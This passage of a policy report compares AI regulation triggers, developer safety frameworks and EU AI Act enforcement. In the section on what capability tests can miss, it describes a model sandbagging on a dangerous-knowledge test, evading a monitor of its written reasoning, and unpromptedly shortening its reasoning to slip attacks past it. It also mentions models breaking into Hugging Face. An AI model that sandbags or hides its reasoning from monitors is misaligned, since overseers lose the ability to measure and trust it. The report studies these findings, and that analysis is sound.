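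King would require a company to meet only one of the two tests. That would cover the research venture, but because the bill counts gross revenue from any business, it would also put a supermarket chain that trained one frontier model in the top tier. Using only the spending test would cover the venture and keep the supermarket chain out of the top tier.

### How many models cross each line

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models at or above 10^25. Epoch estimates that only two exceed 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a much less certain 1.5 × 10^26. It could not rule out that another 22 models also reach 10^25.

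The counts should be much higher by now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass that threshold in the coming months.

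A regulator might face more models than the 10^26 forecast suggests, because Epoch counts a model and its refinements as one. The Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1 by training its V3 model further, so Epoch does not count R1 separately. A law that treated each release as a new model would count both.

### How well compute stands in for danger

Prices can fall without any drop in training compute. If the price of chips halves, a developer pays half as much for 10^26 operations but still performs 10^26 of them. Competition between sellers can also lower the price of using a model, regardless of how it was trained. The training compute needed for a given ability falls when researchers find better algorithms or data.

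A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Cheaper chips bring more developers over the threshold, including some who are far behind the frontier, and better algorithms allow a developer to build a dangerous model while staying below it.

California's legislature tried to account for falling chip prices in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how an amendment limited the bill to models whose training compute cost at least $100 million, in addition to the 10^26-operation threshold. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. If the hourly price fell to $1, they would cost about $70 million, and a developer could use roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.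 The dollar condition would have raised the compute threshold automatically as chips got cheaper, but it would not have adjusted for better algorithms.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts, causes a different problem. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained heavily this way and beat earlier frontier models at mathematics and coding without the giant initial training run many people had expected. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers estimated by mid-2025 that training after the initial run made up 10 to 20% of the total, and many expected the share to grow.

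If a model's initial training run takes 8 × 10^25 operations and later training makes up 15% of the total, the total is 9.4 × 10^25, just below the American threshold. At 30%, it is 1.14 × 10^26, just above. A law must therefore say whether later training counts, and the FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Other questions are harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training text, or to repeat part of a run that crashed. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute used to run it might count as training. If a covered model produces a more efficient design, a small model built on that design might need covering too. Legislators could answer each question, but states might answer them differently, and developers would have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

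A training compute threshold doesn't count the compute used when a model runs. Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they have longer to work on an answer, so a customer can make a model more capable after the regulator has classified it. A developer can also have dozens or hundreds of small models work on parts of a task in parallel. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is less dangerous than one large model just because each member took less compute to train.

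Small models can also gain abilities from large ones through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months, and Epoch AI thinks it probably took less than 10^25 operations to train. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25. The European presumption therefore covers GPT-4 and probably misses o3-mini, even though o3-mini is much better at mathematics.

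When a developer distils a model, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines count the compute used for the original as well, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The smaller version therefore remains a general-purpose model in law if the larger one was. The rule is easier to apply within one company, because a rival that trains on another company's outputs may not know how much compute the original took.

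Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 3.6 × 10^25 model in the example, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A modest fine-tune that removes a model's safeguards would use far less than either amount. The FRONTIER Act is less clear. It adds fine-tuning compute to that of the original run, so a small firm that adapts a frontier model might count as a frontier developer, though the money tests would keep it out of the higher tiers.

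These problems are serious for a law that relies on compute alone, but less so if compute is a first filter and a regulator then examines the model, as the EU's rebuttal and designation routes allow. The American triggers have no equivalent, so a regulator applying them could not exempt an obsolete model above the threshold or add a small, dangerous one below it.

### Capability as the trigger

A law could instead apply to models that can do dangerous things. King suggests that the FRONTIER Act cover a model if it crosses the compute line or scores high enough on any of several benchmarks that the Commerce Department would choose and update. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further and would permanently ban a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie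 Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

S. 2938 defines superintelligence more narrowly, so a system could meet one bill's definition but not the other's. Under S. 2938, a system must be able to work autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The definitions also differ in practical effect, because S. 2938 uses the term only to specify what its testing programme should look for.

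Ball and Ramakrishnan object to capability triggers on three grounds. Researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. And if finding a dangerous capability brings developers under the law, they have a reason not to look, which is bad because the public depends on them for most of what it knows about these risks. Better tests would weaken the first two objections but not the third.

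King's version withstands these objections fairly well because a low score could not exempt a model that had crossed the compute line. Benchmarks would only add models to those covered, such as capable distilled models. Developers of smaller models would still be tempted to hide what their models can do, so the department would have to run the tests itself or have an independent tester run them. Even then, models that can recognise tests might score below their real ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept that it may be reasonable to regulate any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, if lawmakers draft the trigger cautiously.

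### Regulating the company

Models that fall below a compute threshold often come from companies that have also trained much larger ones, as o3-mini did. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose that a law on frontier AI should cover companies. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing AI with broad, human-like abilities in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Because the test doesn't depend on revenue, it would cover the research venture that the FRONTIER Act puts in its lowest tier.

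Their main argument is that much of the danger lies outside any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also have a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two could be dangerous together. Rules that apply to one model at a time would not cover these risks.

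The proposal also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify which changes make a model new. A law that covers companies can instead require reports at regular intervals, and before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether or not the developer calls the result a new model.

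Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions. A bank's safe product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's procedures fail, whereas a pill seldom becomes riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. A widely used AI system resembles the bank's product because it needs continuous monitoring against new attacks. The comparison is persuasive for models that a company runs on its own servers, but weaker for models whose parameters anyone can download, since the company cannot monitor or repair the copies.

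One objection is that companies could split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few firms at the frontier. They are probably right, but the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together and defines them only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this omits subsidiaries that the parent controls directly, which is presumably a drafting mistake.

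A more serious objection is that spending thresholds will miss small companies once dangerous capabilities become cheap to develop. If a firm with $50 million could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this. They argue that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks, and that society would have to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. These arguments defend company-based rules only as one part of a system of regulation, as Ball and Ramakrishnan intend.

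The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 are hybrids that cover a company because of the compute used to train one of its models, then regulate some of what the company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this design a sensible intermediate step, but it keeps some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold. A developer could spend $20 billion on models trained with 9 × 10^25 operations each and have no obligations under the FRONTIER Act. Even a very large developer's safety framework, its written plan for managing catastrophic risks, only has to cover its frontier models, so a small model made by distillation could fall outside it.

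### Who may move the line

A compute threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models should rise as those models grow, while one meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall as algorithms improve. Epoch AI's central forecast has the largest training runs growing 4.6-fold a year, which would take a threshold of 10^26 to about 2.1 × 10^27 after two years. If the compute needed for the dangerous ability halved every year, a threshold starting at 10^26 would have to fall to 2.5 × 10^25 in the same period. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of about 85, so no single number could serve both purposes.

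The European Commission can quickly raise or lower its threshold, and add benchmarks, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also supported a revision. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, Bertuzzi found, it still had not committed to a change.

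American lawmakers disagree about how much of this power to delegate. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. S. 2938 lets the Energy Secretary propose an entirely new definition, which takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill, would delegate the most. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to redefine the companies and technology the Act covers within 90 days and then every year. That would keep the law current, but a company could not tell from the statute whether it would be covered the following year.

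The FRONTIER Act requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the compute and money thresholds at least every two years, but allows the Under Secretary only to "increase" them. The bill also requires each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If better algorithms make models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, meeting that requirement would mean lowering the compute threshold, which Congress would have to do by passing another law.

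King recommends letting the Under Secretary raise or lower the compute threshold. Allowing only increases protects small developers from a regulator that keeps extending its reach. But the financial tests already keep small developers out of the two higher tiers, so a lower compute threshold would expose them only to the basic duties of a frontier developer.

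## Capability levels in developers' own safety frameworks

While legislators sort models mainly by training compute, the largest developers also sort their own models by capability. Anthropic published a safety framework based on capability levels in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Developers first wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but California, New York and the European Union have since started to require them.

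### If-then commitments

The frameworks grew out of what Anthropic calls "if-then" commitments, under which a developer must apply certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. A developer can make this promise before the danger exists and doesn't have to pay for the safeguards until it does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a four-step process.

1. Name a dangerous capability. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, if tests can measure it, if older tools could not cause the same harm, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe starts at about 50 people.
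2. Set a level. OpenAI uses two: "High" for capabilities that significantly increase an existing danger, and "Critical" for those that create a new kind of danger.
3. Test for it. Nobody can safely test whether a model helps someone build a real weapon, so OpenAI uses substitutes, such as questions about failed laboratory work. It chooses in advance the score that suggests a model has reached the level, and an internal group then weighs the scores with other evidence.
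4. Require safeguards. A model at High needs them before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, because it could do damage from inside the company.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follows the same pattern. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the first three steps but has loosened the fourth.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
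|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI with unintended goals; automated research | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; AI with unintended goals |
| Levels | Four capability thresholds | High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels |
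| What a level triggers | Safeguards that Anthropic plans to apply, and published risk analysis; delay only in certain competitive situations | High: security controls, plus safeguards against misuse for biology and cybersecurity. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tighter security, and a review of the safety case before release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |

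Anthropic's list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the only area in which OpenAI has rated a model Critical. All three companies make the final decision themselves. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that rivals already create. Anthropic requires outside review only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need.

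### Help with biological weapons

The companies define their first level for biological weapons similarly. OpenAI's High level covers a model that gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Anthropic's first threshold covers significant help to people such as those with an undergraduate science degree. Google DeepMind's covers help to people with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale.

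OpenAI uses four tests for its High capability level. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results for Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Astra refuses many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculates a cautious score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct | Score that suggests High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
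| Correcting errors in published laboratory methods | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Knowledge that normally comes from hands-on work | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The thresholds are based on human experts' performance. Astra passed three of the four tests, though it passed the third only because of how OpenAI counted refusals. OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution. The company may retire two of the tests Astra passed because models now score so well on them that the results reveal little, which would leave Astra with one pass and one fail.

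Anthropic has the same difficulty. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. A long trial it supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models are available. Anthropic responded by applying its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to the relevant models from May 2025. These include software that blocks dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Google DeepMind reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold, which the company sets below the capability level itself so that it has time to prepare.

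The second level concerns new weapons, and the two developers' responses to it differ sharply. OpenAI would halt development if a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could itself make a biological threat without human help. Anthropic's equivalent is a model that could replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. For such a model, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. It recommends that the industry do much more, including adopting security roughly at the fourth of five levels on a scale by the research organisation RAND, but it does not promise to do so alone.

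Astra scored below the indicative thresholds on all four of OpenAI's current tests for the Critical biology level. In one test, the model predicts how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals. Astra's best score was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI set that threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that the choice was difficult. No experiment has shown that a model becomes able to help design a new pathogen at a score of 0.75, or that it cannot do so at 0.45.

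### What OpenAI did when a model reached Critical

Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

OpenAI had already paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after other models broke into Hugging Face in July. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra and was pausing any work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI's *Path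 to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August and confirms the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI released the model two days later.

Under the new safeguards, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, isolated its training environments and monitored the model whenever it used tools. Staff were expected to stop the activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

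A test result therefore did slow a valuable project and bring in expensive protections within weeks. But OpenAI had not decided in advance what safeguards a Critical model would need. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out this gap. OpenAI wrote the standard during the delay and then judged that it had met it. It had also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) found the rewrite still in progress eleven days after the first warning about Astra.

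It is unclear whether the smaller training runs broke OpenAI's promise to "halt further development". The promise applied only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could say that its new controls met that condition, and nobody outside the company had the authority to decide whether they did.

### What capability tests can miss

Testers can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. OpenAI treats each test result as a lower bound on the model's ability because the model might do better with better instructions, better tools or more time.

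Astra's cyber results show how much test conditions matter. In tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to break into a widely used browser. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. The results are compatible because the targets differed, but someone who had seen only Irregular's results might reasonably have given Astra a lower rating.

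Tests can also overstate ability. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI suspects this was partly because it had memorized some of them in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one from memory. OpenAI built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

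More worryingly, a model could deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Astra's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told it to sandbag. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

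Sandbagging makes low ratings less reliable than high ones, because a model can hide an ability but cannot easily fake a working attack on a browser. Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity is therefore fairly reliable, more so than its ratings of below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement.

OpenAI's main reply is that Astra did these things under instruction. When researchers told it to sandbag and mentioned the monitor, but did not tell it to evade detection, it did not try to hide. OpenAI also found that Astra could not conceal the long reasoning that harder tasks require. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the system card, argues that the evidence does not justify that last claim. Another OpenAI test also weakens the reply. Researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, without being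 asked, and the monitor missed more of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of them, which is a good argument for monitoring actions, at least where the harmful action is obvious. Sandbagging is harder to catch this way, because a wrong answer on a biology test looks the same whether or not it is deliberate.

### Levels that are hard to pin down

Even a perfect test needs a clearly defined level to test for, and that level is hardest to define for automated AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates sharply. The pace would have to be double both what Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI. Automation would also have to be a plausible cause, and further acceleration likely. A steady or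 slowing pace would not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. For example, if more compute and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

METR estimates Anthropic's recent acceleration at between 1.3 and 3 times, so it may or may not have reached a doubling. OpenAI's speed threshold for its Critical level is much higher, at five times the 2024 rate for several months, although a superhuman AI researcher would also meet that level. A threefold acceleration could cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's speed threshold.

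OpenAI's lower level for self-improvement is no easier to apply. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Astra solved 78% of a set of real research bugs that had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix, and OpenAI still rated it below High. By October, the company's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. An outsider could reasonably think that these agents already help as much as such an assistant would.

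In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, acting as if it has is sensible if the safeguard is a report or a filter, but much harder if the safeguard is a long pause.

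### Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework required a pause if safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original version as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

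The February rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its models had come close to some capability levels without clearly passing them, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. Second, the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to put in place the safeguards needed at higher levels. For example, RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers impossible at present, and thinks achieving it will likely require help from national security agencies.

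These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. On the cost-benefit test, the delay would reduce the danger from one company but increase it from the others. The new policy therefore makes a promise to delay depend on what rivals do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
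|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model above the automated-research threshold, and clearly no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| Rivals are close, and at least one has weak or unknown safety measures | No promise to delay |

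The last situation is the most likely in a close race. The promises also apply only above the automated-research threshold, whose definition Anthropic revised in April and July and admits is hard to put into practice. A model's ability to help design a new biological weapon would not trigger them by itself. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but outsiders cannot enforce that statement of intent.

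One critic, in a discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the old text clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and that making an unconditional policy conditional is a massive change. If Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on rivals, it could have said so in 2023. The critic is right about the promise, even if Anthropic is right about competition. Employees, customers and legislators may have relied on a commitment that the company withdrew before keeping it required any major sacrifice.

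The decision drew public attention again on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February change, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Since the signatories included both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development, the statement shows distrust of Anthropic more clearly than agreement about what it should do.

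OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. This is stricter than having no commitment, but how far OpenAI can lower its requirements still depends on the safeguards of the least careful developer.

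### Developers that rewrite their own rules

Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026, five of them that year. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as one in April 2026 that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside review. Others relaxed it. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had completed a set of evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protecting models against theft by sophisticated insiders.

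Anthropic gave reasons for each of these changes. It argued that rushing tests made them worse, and that insiders were few, while the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. These reasons are plausible, and a rule written in 2023 for chatbots would fit today's agents badly. Anthropic's board must also approve changes, and the company publishes a log of them. Each year it pays an outside party to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether those procedures are good enough.

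A company that can change a safeguard when it becomes inconvenient is less constrained than one that must first persuade somebody else. Anthropic accepts much of this point, and its policy proposes that third parties decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

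## The European Union's duties for models with systemic risk

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can overrule a developer's judgment that its safeguards are good enough. It can demand the evidence, test the model and, if necessary, take it off the European market. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office.

### Rules for uses and rules for models

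The Act classifies AI separately by use and by model. The dates below reflect the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026.

| What the Act sorts | Tier | Example | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Prohibited | Social scoring | Nobody may sell or use it | February 2025 |
| Uses | High-risk | Software that ranks job applicants | Conformity assessment before sale | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
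| Uses | Transparency | Chatbots and deepfakes | People must be able to tell that AI is involved | 2 August 2026 |
| Uses | Minimal risk | Spam filters | No specific duties | Not applicable |
| Models | All general-purpose models | A mid-sized language model | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content | 2 August 2025 |
| Models | Models with systemic risk | A frontier model | The same, plus risk assessment, safeguards, security and incident reports | 2 August 2025 |

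The Act's rules for models and its rules for products both apply when one company builds a product on another's model. A firm that builds hiring software on an OpenAI model is responsible for the software but knows little about how OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI must therefore give the firm the documentation it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet its own legal duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended law, under which a national regulator investigating a high-risk system can ask the AI Office for information about the model inside it. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

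### What providers must do

Article 53 covers every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used in training. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model has systemic risk.

A provider based outside the EU usually needs a representative there who keeps the documentation for ten years. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, they must resign and tell the AI Office why.

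A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so they can give this notice before training ends. The provider must then meet the duties in Article 55. That article is less than a page long, and the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter resembles the developers' own frameworks.

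| Step | What Article 55 requires | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Assess possible systemic risks at EU level and their sources | Always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
| Set acceptance criteria | Nothing explicit | Define measurable risk tiers in advance, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable |
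| Evaluate | Use state-of-the-art tests, including attempts to make the model misbehave | Bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions |
| Mitigate | Reduce systemic risks | Keep suitable safeguards in place throughout the model's life |
| Secure the model | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | State which attackers the security must withstand, including insiders |
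| Report incidents | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The acceptance criteria matter most, because they determine whether a developer should release a model. As with voluntary frameworks, the developer writes them, so two companies could judge the same risk differently. But a signatory must send the AI Office its framework and a report on each model, and the Office can dispute the reasoning. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, and the developer does not have to wait for a reply before selling it.

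The Code may be stricter on some points than developers' current policies. For example, it expects protection against insiders, while Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has excluded sophisticated insiders from its scope since 2025.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. They can also expect more requests for information, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

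The difference between the Code and the Act could matter in a dispute. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act. Article 55 requires testing but does not specify who must do it, so Meta could argue that good internal tests are enough. Signing the Code does not guarantee compliance with the Act. Only a harmonised European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and until one exists the Code is the main guide.

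### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

The Commission usually uses its formal powers in sequence. Under Article 91, it can request documents and other information it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Office can ask for access through an API or to the source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to test the model. Under Article 93, the Commission can require safeguards, restrict sales of the model, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

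Until the Commission's power to demand access to models began in August 2026, the EU depended on developers' goodwill. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic reportedly said the invitation had come at short notice. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began.

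Article 93 lets the Commission order providers to comply with Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can order new safeguards only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It can restrict or recall a model whenever that is "necessary and appropriate", but a developer would probably argue that such a severe step is unnecessary until someone has tested the model.

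The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq explains that the same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request for information or obstructs an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for these cases, but Article 101, which covers these fines, sets a single maximum. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, including a research venture with no revenue, even if it had spent billions on training.

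Employees of a provider can report violations anonymously, and companies that build on a model can file a complaint against its provider. Other members of the public have fewer options, because the general complaints tool excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). So a company hacked by an escaped AI agent could not use the tool to complain about the developer's risk assessment.

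Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. These two teams would have 110 people combined if all the new staff joined them. Christoph cites a report by the campaign group Pour Demain, which recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

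### The first requests and the July break-ins

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers began. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq gives it as 29 August, which must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them.

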